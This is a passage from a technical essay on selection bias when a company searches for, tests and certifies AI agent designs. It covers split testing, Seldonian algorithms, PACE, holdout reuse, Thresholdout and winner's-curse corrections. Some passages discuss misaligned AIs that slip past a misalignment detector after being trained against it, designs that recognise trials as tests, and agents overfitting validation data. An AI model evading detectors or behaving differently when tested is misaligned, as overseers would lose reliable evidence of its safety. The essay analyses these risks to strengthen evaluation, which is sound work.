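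Cho and colleagues compared testing one cutoff with testing several. Testing several helped most when the differences were small compared with the noise, because 20% of the data often pointed to the wrong cutoff. In their problem, each person's outcome can count towards the estimate for many cutoffs, so an extra finalist makes the pass mark slightly stricter but requires no extra data, whereas an extra finalist in the company's final test requires hundreds of trials.

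No single fraction is best for every problem. The code in *Safety Test*, a University of Massachusetts tutorial, uses 40% of the data for selection and 60% for the test. Neufeld and colleagues tried 50%, 75% and 90% for selection in a problem with 200 observations. Larger shares improved the selection but widened the confidence intervals. *Available Guardrails* (2026) splits the selection data again, using one part to construct candidates and another to choose among them. According to the paper, this helps only if the reduction in selection bias outweighs the effect of smaller samples.

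If the company only needed to pick the best design, not certify it, it should spend all its trials on comparison. In *Valuing Winners*, Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026) distinguish the overstatement in a winner's score from regret, which is how much worse the chosen option is than the best one. Regret depends only on which option wins, and in their simulations the ordinary estimate from the full data was the best guide for that choice, even though it overstated the winner's value. So a company that holds back test data accepts a slightly worse choice in return for knowing how good it is.

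### What a wider search adds

Searching more designs with the predictor uses none of the 3,000 trials, but the benefit shrinks quickly. For normally distributed scores, the chance that a design lies more than x standard deviations out falls roughly as e^(−x²/2). Among K designs, the best one tends to lie near the point where the expected number beyond it is about one, so K × e^(−x²/2) ≈ 1, which gives

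x ≈ √(2 ln K)

This is somewhat too high for realistic values of K, but it shows how slowly the maximum grows. The more accurate values given earlier are 3.24 for 1,000 designs and 4.87 for a million, so searching a thousand times as many designs moves the maximum only 50% further from the average.

In the running example, searching a million designs instead of 1,000 would lower the winner's average true failure rate from 9.1% to about 7.6%. Halving the predictor's errors while still searching 1,000 would lower it to 8.0%. The 7.6% figure is probably too optimistic, because it assumes that the predictor's errors stay normally distributed at the extremes. The model already fails there, giving the winner an average score of −0.2%, which is impossible for a failure rate.

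### How likely a passing design is to be safe

As the earlier 299-trial example showed, a design that passes may still be unsafe more often than not if the search rarely returns a safe winner. In terms of odds,

odds of safe after a pass = odds of safe before × (chance that a safe design passes / chance that an unsafe design passes)

Suppose safe designs pass the test 90% of the time and unsafe ones 5% of the time. A pass then multiplies the odds that a design is safe by 18. If half of all winners are safe, a pass raises the odds from 1:1 to 18:1, so a winner that passes has a 95% chance of being safe. If only one winner in twenty is safe, a pass on the same test raises the odds from 1:19 to 18:19, or a 49% chance.

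Searching harder can lower the starting share if a few designs exploit a flaw in the predictor. Suppose one design in 1,000 is unsafe but gets a near-perfect score because of such a flaw, and wins whenever it is among the candidates. When no such design is among the candidates, the winner is safe 90% of the time.

| Designs searched | Chance that none exploits the flaw | Winners that are safe | Winners that are safe, after a pass |
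|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 81% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 33% | 90% |
| 3,000 | 5% | 4% | 46% |

A search of 100 designs will usually miss the flaw, and a search of 3,000 will almost certainly find it. The wider search changes which designs reach the test, but it does not make the test less valid.

These figures assume that every unsafe winner is just at the limit, where it has the best chance of passing. A design that fails 5% of the time would complete 299 trials without a failure only about twice in ten million attempts. The test is therefore very likely to reject designs that are far worse than the limit, but it offers no protection if a design recognises the trials as tests or the judge overlooks its failures.

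A stricter test can compensate for a low starting share of safe designs. If one winner in twenty is safe and safe designs still pass 90% of the time, the company needs a false-pass rate of about 0.25% to make a passing design 95% likely to be safe. With a 1% limit on the failure rate, that requires about 600 trials without a failure instead of 299. But a design must fail less than about 0.018% of the time to have a 90% chance of passing that test. If the company used all 3,000 trials, it could allow up to 15 failures and keep the false-pass rate below 0.25%. A design that fails 0.35% of the time would then pass about 93% of the time.

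The company rarely knows the starting share, and the record of earlier winners becomes less relevant after it widens the search or changes the predictor. A cautious company would therefore make its test stricter when it searches harder, even though the false-pass rate itself does not require this.

### Testing in a fixed order

A company can sometimes test several designs without dividing the allowed error among them. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) presents a general method for choosing the settings of a trained model, such as the confidence it needs before it gives an answer. For each setting, the method tests the hypothesis that the error rate is above the limit. The settings that pass form a certified set. Because the guarantee covers the whole set at once, the user may choose any setting in it for any reason, including how well it did on the same data.

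One way to build the set is fixed-sequence testing. The user orders the settings before looking at the test data, tests each in turn at the full error rate α, and stops at the first that fails. The procedure can pass an unsafe setting only if it passes the first unsafe one in the order. That happens with probability at most α, so the later tests do not raise the overall chance of passing an unsafe setting above α.

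Testing in order suits a design with an adjustable setting, such as a safety filter that the company can make more or less strict. A stricter filter is probably safer but blocks more useful work, so the company would test the strictest setting first, loosen it step by step, and deploy the most useful setting that passed. For a 1% limit, 3,000 trials are enough to test ten settings in order, with 299 trials each. With the Bonferroni correction, they are enough for only six.

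Fixed-sequence testing is a poor way to find one safe design among unrelated finalists, because a single unlucky result ends it. A first finalist that fails 0.1% of the time has a 26% chance of failing the 299-trial test, and if it does, the company certifies nothing, however good the other nine are. The order must also come from the predictor or other selection evidence, because sorting the finalists by their test results would bring back the bias the procedure is meant to avoid.

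Angelopoulos and colleagues describe two compromises. The user can start at several points in the order and divide α among them, or give each candidate its own share of α and pass on the share of any candidate that succeeds. For example, the company could test its favourite at 4% and a backup at 1%. At these levels, a 1% limit requires 321 clean trials for the favourite and 459 for the backup. If the favourite passes, its 4% goes to the backup, which can then pass at 5% instead of 1%.

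### Seldonian algorithms

A Seldonian algorithm combines the search and the test in one program that may refuse to give an answer. The name comes from a character in Isaac Asimov's novel *Foundation*. In 2019, Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, set out the general framework. The user defines a measure of bad behaviour and the largest acceptable chance that the algorithm returns a solution that breaks the limit. A typical algorithm then works as follows:

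1. It splits the data into candidate data and safety data.
2. Using only the candidate data, it looks for the solution that performs best among those it expects to pass the safety test.
3. It tests that one solution on the safety data.
4. If the solution passes, the algorithm returns it. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found".

The safety test is the same single test of a frozen winner, so the search can use any method that leaves the safety data alone. The second step is new in that the search takes the coming test into account, since a search for performance alone would often pick a solution that fails. Predictions of the test result from the candidate data tend to be too optimistic, because the search has already fitted the solution to those data. UMass' *A Simple Seldonian Algorithm* deals with this by doubling the margin of error in the prediction, which the tutorial calls a hack.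 The doubling affects only how often the search succeeds, since the safety test keeps its usual margin.

Thomas and colleagues tested the approach on records of 43,303 Brazilian students, predicting university grades from entrance exams. Standard methods predicted grades that were too high for men and too low for women. The Seldonian versions kept the difference between the average errors for men and women within 0.05 grade points, with a probability of about 95%. In a simulation of insulin dosing for diabetes, a standard algorithm often proposed changes that made low blood sugar more common, even though its objective penalised low blood sugar. The Seldonian algorithm never did this in 200 trials, and it could improve on the initial treatment with one to five months of data.

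The simple version of the safety test is unsuitable for rare failures because it uses Student's t-test, which estimates uncertainty from the spread of the observed results. If the sample contains no failures, the spread is zero, and so is the estimated uncertainty. A design that fails exactly 1% of the time has a 37% chance of getting through 100 trials without a failure and so passing a test for a 1% limit, even though the test is supposed to pass such a design at most 5% of the time. Thomas and colleagues call algorithms that rely on such approximations quasi-Seldonian. The company should use the exact binomial rule instead.

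The option to return nothing is useful only if the company has something safe to use instead. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017) suggests going back to the existing solution. But if a search repeatedly replaces its own starting point, the existing solution may be an earlier mistake. *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (2026) examined 25 cases in which none of the available programs, including the current one, passed all the tests. The current program was unsafe in 14 cases and otherwise incorrect in the other 11, while the original program was correct in all 25. The 14 unsafe cases came from only three lines of descent, so they are much weaker evidence than 14 independent failures. Still, they show why the company should name its fallback in advance and test it too.

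Seldonian algorithms work best when a search is automatic and will run many times, such as one that adapts an agent to each new customer, because nobody has to decide each time whether a disappointing result is good enough. For a single decision about one agent, the company can get the same guarantee by freezing the winning agent and committing to reject it if it fails the test.

### Dropping losing arms, as in clinical trials

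Some clinical trials choose and test a treatment in a single study. The researchers randomly assign patients to a control group or to one of several arms, each given a different dose or drug. Partway through, they drop the arms that are doing badly and enrol more patients in the best one. The final analysis may include that arm's early patients as well as its later ones, but the researchers then have to correct for having used the early results to select the arm.

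The company could do the same with the trials it used to compare finalists. A simple correction is to treat all the original finalists as if they had reached the final test, and apply Bonferroni to the pooled trials. This is valid because an unsafe finalist can pass only if its early and later trials are all clean, and there are only m finalists that could do so. Whether pooling is worthwhile depends on how many finalists there were and how many early trials each one had:

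| Comparison, followed by 1,000 trials of the best | Limit from the 1,000 new trials alone | Limit from pooled trials, corrected |
|---|---|---|
| 2 finalists × 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.18% |
| 4 finalists × 500 | 0.30% | 0.29% |
| 20 finalists × 100 | 0.30% | 0.54% |

All these limits assume that the counted trials are clean. With two finalists, the winner adds 1,000 early trials to the final test, which more than makes up for the correction. With twenty, it adds only 100, and the company would do better to ignore them. Pooling therefore suits clinical trials with a few arms and scarce patients, or tests of agents that are expensive to run. The company must decide whether to pool before the comparison, since picking the more favourable analysis afterwards would be another form of selection.

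Neufeld and colleagues describe data carving, a more precise correction that uses all the data for the final estimate but calculates how the results would be distributed given that this candidate won. It is more powerful than a plain split because it also uses the information left in the early data after selection. However, it requires an exact description of the selection rule and often a difficult calculation, and ready-made software is generally not available. If engineers chose the finalists partly by judgement, the company cannot write down such a rule, so a plain split is safer.

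## Using the same test again after a design fails

A company whose winner fails the test will usually repair it or pick another design, and then test again. Suppose the winner from the running example, with its true failure rate of 9.1%, is tested against the 5% limit. It fails about 272 of the 3,000 trials, far above the pass mark of 130, and the engineers will want to study those failures. They can do so freely if they test the next design on new tasks, where the only added risk is another chance of a false pass. Reusing the same tasks adds a second risk, that the next design may pass because the engineers fitted it to those tasks.

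### New trials for every attempt

Testing one design after another on new trials increases the overall chance of a false pass, just as testing several finalists does. If a search keeps returning designs exactly at the limit, and each has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes reaches 51% after fourteen attempts. A company that keeps trying will eventually pass an unsafe design, even if it runs every test correctly.

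To prevent this, the company can set one error allowance for the whole project and divide it among the attempts. If it will make at most m attempts, it can use the Bonferroni correction and give each α/m. If it doesn't know how many attempts it will need, it can give the first half of the allowance, the second a quarter, and so on. The shares never add up to more than the total. For a 1% limit on the failure rate and a total allowance of 5%, this gives:

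| Attempt | Allowed false-pass rate | Clean trials needed | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 368 | 368 |
| 2 | 1.25% | 437 | 805 |
| 3 | 0.63% | 505 | 1,310 |
| 4 | 0.31% | 574 | 1,884 |
| 5 | 0.16% | 643 | 2,527 |

So 3,000 trials cover at least five attempts, and usually more, because a test that allows no failures can stop at the first one. A design that fails 9.1% of the time takes 11 trials on average to fail, and a design at the 1% limit takes about 100. The allowance has to cover every attempt that could have led to a release, including attempts by other teams and any that somebody later calls a rehearsal.

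### Tests that can stop at any time

A near miss also tempts the company to extend the test. Extending an ordinary test raises the chance of a false pass, as an earlier example showed. Other tests keep their error rate no matter when the tester stops. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) proposes one for self-improving agents, which must repeatedly decide whether to adopt a change to their own instructions.

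The test works like a series of bets. The tester runs the current agent and the changed one on the same tasks, and ignores tasks that both solve or both fail. The tester starts with a balance of 1 and bets half of it on the changed agent for each remaining task. The balance is multiplied by 1.5 if only the changed agent solves the task, and halved if only the current agent does. The tester adopts the change if the balance reaches 20, which takes at least eight wins.

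If the change doesn't help, the bets are fair at best, so the average stake never rises above 1. If more than one series in twenty reached a stake of 20, the average would be higher than 1. So the chance of ever adopting a useless change is at most 5%, however long the tester keeps testing.

The company can test a failure rate in the same way. Suppose it wants to show that the rate is below 1% and expects a rate of about 0.1%. It multiplies the stake by 0.999/0.99 after each clean trial and by 0.001/0.01 after each failure. The bet is then fair for a design at the limit and unfavourable for a worse one. A design without failures reaches a stake of 20 after 332 trials, compared with 299 in the fixed test. If the design fails once, the company can continue, and the design can still pass after 587 trials. To combine this with the divided allowance, the company raises the target stake to 40 for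 the first attempt, 80 for the second, and so on.

ZayxShawn tested PACE on small Qwen2.5 models. In one experiment, the starting instructions contained a harmful line, and removing it was the one large improvement available. Greedy acceptance, the simple rule that Hu and Tang studied, made about three changes per run when it reused 40 tasks. On 120 separate tasks, 30% to 42% of those changes did not help. PACE removed the harmful line in each of the five runs per model and changed nothing else. In a second experiment, where no large improvement was available, greedy acceptance made 13 to 21 changes per run and PACE made fewer than one.

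PACE limits the error for each proposed change, not for the whole run. If an agent considers 200 useless changes, it may adopt up to ten of them on average. ZayxShawn argues against dividing the error allowance across the run, because a variant that did so sometimes missed the real improvement. That is reasonable for prompt tuning, where a bad change does little harm. A company that wants to certify an agent should divide the allowance and accept the missed improvements. PACE's proof also doesn't cover reusing the same 40 tasks to generate later proposals.

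### Selecting with a detector or training against it

In *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, a post on the forum LessWrong, MacDermott (2025) argues that retrying until a design passes a test has very different results from training on the test, though it can look like a slow form of it. In the post's example, developers have a list of training ideas, 90% of which produce a misaligned AI, meaning one with goals its developers did not intend. They also have a detector that passes 90% of aligned AIs and 10% of misaligned ones, but a small change to a misaligned AI's weights would be enough to get that AI past the detector.

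If the developers train the AI to pass, MacDermott expects only about 10% of the results to be aligned, because training will mostly turn detectable misalignment into undetectable misalignment. If they leave the detector out of training and throw away every AI that fails, the odds of alignment among those that pass are

(10 : 90) × (90 : 10) = 1 : 1

so half of them are aligned. The developers would need five or six attempts on average to get a pass.

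The arithmetic is correct, and it doesn't conflict with the 51% above, which assumed that every design was unsafe. Here one in ten designs is good, and the first AI to pass is as likely to be aligned if it passes on the twentieth attempt as on the first. But this holds only if the attempts are independent draws from a list with a known success rate. A reply, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, objects that the ideas come from the same community and share its blind spots, so each failure should make the developers less confident in the whole list.

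The effect can be large. Suppose there is an even chance that 20% of the ideas work or that none do. The average success rate is still 10%, but now the number of failures matters:

| Failures before the first pass | Chance that the AI that passes is aligned |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 5 | 34% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 3% |

After twenty failures, the developers should conclude that, most likely, none of their ideas work and the detector has made a mistake. MacDermott accepts the point about shared causes and adds that a weak detector helps little when good designs are rare.

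The argument also assumes that failures do not shape the next attempt. MacDermott acknowledges that real developers use earlier scores to decide what to try next, but expects the resulting overfitting to be much milder than the effect of training. That may be true when developers move on to a different idea, but engineers who keep patching a failed design until it passes are doing roughly what training does, with fewer steps. The argument therefore supports discarding a failed design much more than repairing it.

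The reply also points out that training on a detector can sometimes produce a safer AI. If training raised the share of aligned AIs from 10% to 60%, the developers would do better than with selection, which gives 50%, even if the detector became useless. But they would need a different test to certify the result, because every AI would now pass the detector.

### Counting what the test has revealed

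If the company tests the repaired design on the same 3,000 tasks, it still has to run the design 3,000 times. It saves only the work of writing and setting up new tasks, though that may be a lot of work for realistic agent tasks. The damage from this reuse depends on how much the engineers learned from the earlier results.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues began the general study of this problem in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2015). They gave a simple counting argument in a second paper that year, *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. Suppose everything the engineers learn from the test fits into b bits, such as b yes-or-no answers. There are at most 2ᵇ possible sets of answers. If everything else that affects the engineers' work stays the same, each set leads to one design, so they can produce at most 2ᵇ designs.

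For any one of these designs, Hoeffding's inequality caps the chance that its failure rate on n tasks is more than ε below its true rate. The cap is e^(−2nε²). The chance that this happens to any of the 2ᵇ designs is therefore at most 2ᵇ × e^(−2nε²). Setting this equal to α and solving for ε gives

ε = √((b ln 2 + ln(1/α)) / 2n)

With probability at least 1 − α, the final design's true failure rate is no more than ε above its measured rate, however the engineers used the feedback. At 95% confidence, ε is:

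| Bits of feedback | 3,000 tasks | 10,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.2 points | 1.2 points |
| 10 | 4.1 points | 2.2 points |
| 100 | 11.0 points | 6.0 points |

A failure count out of 3,000 takes about 12 bits, so nine reported counts use about 100 bits. A list of the tasks a design failed can take up to 3,000 bits, which gives an ε of 59 points. Once the engineers have read the transcripts of the 272 failures, the bound offers no useful protection.

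Pass-or-fail answers need far fewer tasks than the table suggests if the company stops at the first pass. The company reaches a fifth attempt only after four failures, so there is only one possible history and one possible fifth design. Fourteen attempts can therefore involve only fourteen designs, which the Bonferroni correction covers. For a 1% limit, each design would have to complete 561 tasks without a failure, and all fourteen could use the same tasks. Whoever holds the test must then tell the engineers only that the design failed, because even the stopping time would reveal roughly where the failure occurred.

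### How badly exact scores can mislead

Many test holders report an exact score every time, which a searcher can exploit. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack on competitions in which contestants predict hidden yes-or-no labels. The contestant submits k sets of random guesses, keeps the sets that got at least half the labels right, and submits their majority vote. These sets agree with the hidden labels slightly more often than chance, and the vote adds up their small advantages. With n hidden labels, the final score exceeds 50% by an amount that grows like √(k/n), even though the vote is still right only half the time on new labels.

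The same thing can happen without an attacker. Dwork and colleagues simulated an analyst who looks for useful variables among 10,000 columns of random numbers. The analyst keeps variables that correlate with the label in both the training data and the holdout (the data set aside for testing), then combines 500 of them into a classifier. The classifier was over 63% accurate on the holdout, but its true accuracy was 50% because none of the variables was related to the label.

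Adding noise to the answers reduces the damage. Bassily, Nissim and colleagues (2015), in *Algorithmic Stability for Adaptive Data Analysis*, compare how much data it takes to answer k questions to within an error of ε, leaving out constants and some logarithmic factors:

| How the test holder answers | Data needed |
|---|---|
| Exact averages, all questions chosen in advance | log(k)/ε² |
| Exact averages, each question may depend on earlier answers | k/ε² |
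| Averages with suitable noise, each question may depend on earlier answers | √k/ε² |

When questions depend on earlier answers, asking 100 times as many questions takes 100 times as much data if the answers are exact, but only ten times as much if noise is added to them. The noise helps because it hides small accidental patterns in the data that a searcher would otherwise fit.

### Thresholdout

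Dwork and colleagues' second paper turns this idea into a procedure called Thresholdout. The analyst can use the training set freely but can query the holdout only through a program. The test holder first chooses a threshold, an amount of noise and a budget. For each question, such as how often a certain design fails, the program then does the following:

1. It computes the answer on the training set and on the holdout.
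2. It compares the difference between the two with the threshold, after adding random noise to the threshold.
3. If the difference is smaller, it returns the training-set answer. The analyst learns only that the two roughly agree.
4. If the difference is larger, it returns the holdout answer with noise added, and reduces the budget by one.
5. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

Thresholdout uses up its budget only when the analyst has overfitted the training set. With m questions and a budget of B, the amount of data needed for a given accuracy grows with the logarithm of m and, for large budgets, roughly with the square root of B. In a simulation with random numbers, Thresholdout estimated a classifier's accuracy to within its threshold of 4 points.

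The guarantee is of little use to a company with 3,000 trials. For 100 questions, a budget of ten, an error of 5 percentage points and 95% confidence, the formula in the proof requires about 55 million data points. Dwork and colleagues say the constants are not meant for direct use, and their simulation worked with 10,000 data points and looser settings. But the simulation's threshold of 4 percentage points is far too coarse for a company that wants to show a failure rate below 1%.

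### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder for leaderboards, where contestants mainly need to know their best score so far. If a new submission beats the contestant's previous best by more than a set margin, the Ladder rounds the new score and publishes it. Otherwise it repeats the old one. A contestant who submits random guesses soon stops learning anything, because each success raises the score that the next submission has to beat.

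With the Ladder, the error in the best score grows at most like (log(kn)/n)^(1/3) for k submissions and n test items. The number of submissions enters only through a logarithm, whereas the gain from the attack on exact scores grows in proportion to √k. In simulations with 4,000 labels, the attack badly inflated scores on an ordinary leaderboard but gained almost nothing against the Ladder. Blum and Hardt also applied the Ladder to 1,785 real submissions from a contest hosted by the company Kaggle. The ranking barely changed, so the protection did contestants little harm.

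This guarantee is also loose for small tests. With 14 submissions and 3,000 tasks, the theorem allows an error of about 20 percentage points at 95% confidence, even with the best choice of margin. If each contestant has a separate ladder, opening more accounts weakens the protection. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the amount of data needed in that case grows in proportion to the number of accounts. A company that gives ten teams or ten automated researchers separate access to one test has the same problem.

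### Why reuse often does less harm than feared

In 2015, Dwork and colleagues cited Kaggle competitions as clear evidence of overfitting, because entries often scored lower on the final test than on the reused public one. Later studies were more reassuring, including two from 2019 that Bertran, Roth and Wu review in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026). In one, researchers built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two collections of labelled images that had been reused for years. Models were less accurate on the new images, but those that did better on the old tests mostly did better on the new ones too. The other covered more than a hundred Kaggle competitions and found little substantial overfitting.

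Bertran and colleagues suggest this is because successful methods are easy to describe. A researcher may see hundreds of scores, but the method they keep is often a short list of familiar choices. By the counting argument, a design with a short description cannot depend much on the details of the test.

They checked this with AI agents on eight machine-learning tasks, including image classification and language modelling. One agent, the explorer, improved a model over many rounds using its scores on a validation set. Whenever it reached a new best score, a second agent summarised its method in at most 32 tokens (short pieces of text). A third agent then had to rebuild the model from this summary and the training data, without access to the validation set or the explorer's code. In 38 of 41 cases, the rebuilt model came within 5% of the original's score or beat it. With an empty summary, the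 third agent only matched the explorer's first attempt, so the summaries carried useful information.

In another experiment, the explorer learned only whether each new model had beaten its best so far. On all eight tasks, it did as well as it had with full scores, or slightly better. This one-bit version of the Ladder also gives usable guarantees. With at most 50 submissions and seven improvements, the 95% margins on the five classification tasks ranged from about 0.6 to 2.5 points. The actual differences between validation and holdout accuracy were at most 1.9 points.

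The 32-token summaries are weaker proof. If the agents can choose from 100,000 tokens, the counting bound for 5,000 validation examples is about 20 points. The experiment is good evidence that the methods are simple, but it doesn't certify any of the explorer's models.

It also does not show that reuse is harmless in general. The explorers had at least 5,000 validation examples, could not see them, and had neutral instructions. Self-improving loops that reused only 16 items produced badly overstated results, as described earlier. Bertran and colleagues also tried to make their agents overfit by showing them the validation examples and telling them to maximise the score above all else. In 38 of 102 cases, the validation result was more than 10% better than the holdout result. When a fresh agent tried to rebuild the models from 128-token summaries, it fell short of the validation score in all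 38 of these cases and in 6 of the other 64.

Engineers who repair an agent after studying its failures may be closer to this second situation. If they add a special rule for each of 272 failed tasks, the design takes a long description and depends heavily on the test. The company could check for this by asking an outside team to rebuild the design from a short summary, without seeing the test, and then comparing the two versions. This check would still miss some bad designs, such as an agent that refuses every request, because anyone could rebuild that agent from a short summary.

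### Checking an update on the data that chose the original

In one situation, selection bias makes reusing a test safer. Suppose a company picks the best of several models on a set of tasks, trains an updated version of the winner, and wants to know whether the update is an improvement. The winner's score on those tasks is probably inflated, which counts against the update when the two are compared on the same tasks.

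Chen and Li (2026), in *When the Winner's Curse Protects*, prove that under certain conditions, this comparison approves an update that is no better than the original at most 5% of the time. The conditions are:

- The tasks are independent draws from the same source, and each outcome is simply right or wrong.
- The company picked the model with the highest score, with a fixed rule for ties.
- It uses the same scoring for the selection and the comparison.
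- It settled how it would update each candidate, including the training data and random seeds, before it saw the selection results.

The candidates may make the same mistakes. The test counts only the tasks on which the winner and its update differ. A repair is a task that only the update gets right, and a regression is one that only the winner gets right. If the update is no better than the winner, each differing task has at most a 50% chance of being a repair. The company approves the update if a fair coin, tossed once for each differing task, would land heads at least as many times as there were repairs no more than 5% of the time. With ten differing tasks, the update would need at least nine repairs.

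The proof has to show that selection does not make repairs more common. Every repair is a task the original got wrong, and every regression is one it got right. Turning a regression into a repair therefore lowers the original's score and makes it less likely to have been selected. So knowing that the original was selected makes a large number of repairs less likely.

Reuse also saves evaluations, because the company already has the original model's results on the old tasks. With 256 new evaluations, it can compare the two models on 256 old tasks but only 128 new ones, since it has to run both models on each new task. Chen and Li tested the method on 224 groups of models, against a comparison that used only new tasks and the same number of evaluations. In 112 of the groups, they designed half of the updates to help and half to cause forgetting or overfitting.

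| Task | Comparison | Helpful recipes approved | Harmful recipes approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting bank customers' messages | Reused tasks | 22 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Sorting bank customers' messages | New tasks only | 21 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Inflecting words | Reused tasks plus some new ones | 26 of 32 | 1 of 32 |
| Inflecting words | New tasks only | 28 of 32 | 0 of 32 |

The one "harmful" update that passed had improved accuracy by 1.9 points on a separate test. So reuse was safe here, but it was not clearly better at finding good updates. Its extra data roughly made up for the bias against the update, which averaged between 1.1 and 1.8 points across the studies. The other 112 groups came from earlier experiments with smaller improvements, and all 112 updates had done better than the original on separate tests. Of these, 99 passed with reuse and 86 passed with new tasks.

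The guarantee covers one planned update. It doesn't apply if engineers design the update after looking at the tasks the winner failed, and Chen and Li give an example in which the guarantee fails because a choice was based on the selection data. It also doesn't cover a long series of updates, each with its own chance of error. The comparison shows only that the update is better than the original, so an agent that fails 9.1% of the time can improve a lot and still be above a 5% limit.

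### Retraining the predictor on the test results

The failed test also produced 3,000 real outcomes that could improve the predictor, which had ranked the failed design first. Suppose the company retrains the predictor on them, scores the 1,000 designs again and picks a new winner. The old tasks have influenced the choice, even if the new winner has never attempted them. The predictor may have learned which of those tasks are difficult and may give higher scores to designs that do well on them. The company needs new tasks to certify the new winner.

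Choosing among finished predictors uses up less of the evidence than retraining on the outcomes. If the company uses the outcomes only to decide which of eight predictors to trust, and each has already ranked the designs, there are at most eight possible winners, so a Bonferroni correction for eight designs is enough. The choice passes on at most three bits of information about the outcomes, while retraining on all of them can pass on up to 3,000.

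Bengio and colleagues restrict such feedback for a different reason. They want to avoid rewarding a predictor for the effects of its answers, since that could give it goals of its own. They would therefore not let the results of deploying Scientist AI influence the choice of a later version. Those results also could not serve as a training signal, because Scientist AI would learn only from a fixed dataset and its starting assumptions.

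On a plain reading, this rule lets a company reject an agent that failed its trials, search again with the same predictor, and measure how wrong the predictor was. It does not let the company keep whichever version of the predictor led to the best results in use. Retraining the predictor on the trial outcomes is harder to classify. The outcomes are ordinary observations of how an agent behaves, so a later dataset could include them. But the predictor's scores determined which agent went into the trials, so they would have helped produce its next training data. The company could avoid this loop by collecting training outcomes from designs drawn at random, but it would still need other trials to test whichever design the retrained predictor picked.

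## Correcting the winner's score without new trials

A company that has no fresh trials left, or can't yet afford any, can still correct the winner's score if it knows how large the predictor's errors usually are. It can use that and its 1,000 existing scores to estimate how much luck raised the winner's score. The correction can show whether the winner is worth testing, but it doesn't replace a fresh test.

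In the earlier example, the winner scored 3.9%, and the predictor's errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 points. If the company ignored selection, it would report a 95% interval of 3.9 ± 1.96 × 2, or 0.0% to 7.8%. The true failure rate of such a winner averages 9.1%, which is outside that interval.

### Allowing for the fact that this design won

Conditional inference treats the winner's score as one that the company would have reported only if it was the lowest. Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2019), in *Inference on Winners*, develop the method for choices such as the best treatment in a randomised trial. For failure rates, it works as follows:

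1. Take the runner-up's score, L, as given. The winner must have scored below L, so its score follows a normal distribution with everything above L cut off.
2. For each possible true rate μ, calculate the chance that a winning score would be as low as the observed score s, or lower. With Φ for the cumulative normal distribution and σ for the standard deviation of the errors, that chance is

Φ((s − μ)/σ) / Φ((L − μ)/σ)

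3. Keep every μ for which the chance is between 2.5% and 97.5%. These values form the 95% interval.
4. Use the μ that gives a chance of exactly 50% as the corrected estimate. It is too high as often as it is too low.

The result depends heavily on how far the winner is ahead. The last column shows the hybrid method, described below.

| Runner-up's score | Corrected estimate | Conditional 95% interval | Upper end, hybrid method |
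|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 3.9% | 0.0% to 8.0% | 8.1% |
| 5.9% | 4.5% | 0.0% to 11.8% | 11.8% |
| 4.6% | 7.3% | 0.5% to 25% | 13.0% |
| 4.0% | 31% | 2.9% to 151% | 13.0% |

With a lead of 6 points, the winner would almost certainly have won even with a somewhat worse score, so the correction changes almost nothing. With a lead of 0.1 points, the interval extends to an impossible 151%, because the normal model doesn't cap rates at 100%. A design with a very high true rate would hardly ever score below 4.0%, but when it did, its score would nearly always be just below. Once we know the design won, a score of 3.9% is therefore no evidence against even an absurdly high rate.

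Near ties are normal in a large search. Among 1,000 designs like these, the top two scores differ by about 0.7 points on average, as in the third row, and a 6-point lead would practically never occur. Neufeld and colleagues cite a proof that these intervals have infinite expected width.

The method is more useful when there are few options and the data on each are good. Andrews and colleagues applied it to an experiment on charitable giving that tested several offers to match donations. For the best-performing offer, their corrected estimates were below the lower end of the conventional confidence interval.

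### Intervals that cover every possible winner

Simultaneous intervals avoid the problem with near ties. The company gives each of the 1,000 designs an interval, making them wide enough that there is a 95% probability that all the intervals contain the true rates of their designs. The winner's interval is then correct at least that often, whichever design wins. With the Bonferroni correction, each interval extends 4.06 standard deviations, or 8.1 points, either side of the score. The winner's true rate could be anywhere from zero to 12.0%, and 12.0% is the average for all the designs. The interval has to be this wide partly because it is centred on a score that is almost certainly too low.

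The hybrid method of Andrews and colleagues combines the two approaches. It uses a small part of the allowed error, such as a tenth, to build very wide simultaneous intervals. It then uses the rest to calculate an interval conditional on this design having won and on its true rate lying inside its simultaneous interval. In the example, this keeps the upper end at or below 13.0% however close the runner-up is. When the winner is far ahead, the result is almost the same as the ordinary interval.

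Zrnic and Fithian (2024), in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse*, instead narrow the simultaneous interval by paying less attention to designs that had little chance of winning. Their zoom correction has three steps:

1. Take a hypothetical list of true rates for all the designs. Allow every design's score to miss its true rate by the same radius, except that a design far behind the best one may miss by half its distance from the best. Choose the smallest radius for which the chance of any score missing by more than its allowance is at most 5%.
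2. Reject the list if any actual score misses by more than its allowance.
3. Keep every true rate for the winner that appears in at least one list that survives. A shortcut makes it enough to check one worst-case list for each rate.

Designs far behind the best use up little of the allowed error, which leaves more for the designs close to it. As the winner's lead grows, the interval approaches the ordinary interval. The method doesn't require normal or independent errors, only a bound on how often errors of each size occur.

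The zoom correction would not help with the 1,000 designs. At the upper end of the winner's interval, a rival gets the wider allowance only if its score is worse than the winner's by more than four times the radius, or about 32 points. The scores in the example range from about 4% to 20%, so no design is far enough behind, and the interval still ends at 12.0%. The correction is better suited to a few finalists whose scores differ widely.

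### Splitting one score by adding noise

Ordinary sample splitting isn't possible when the predictor gives only one score per design. As Neufeld and colleagues point out, choosing a winner from half of the designs doesn't help, because the other half's scores don't measure that winner. If each score is an average over many test items, the company can split the items instead.

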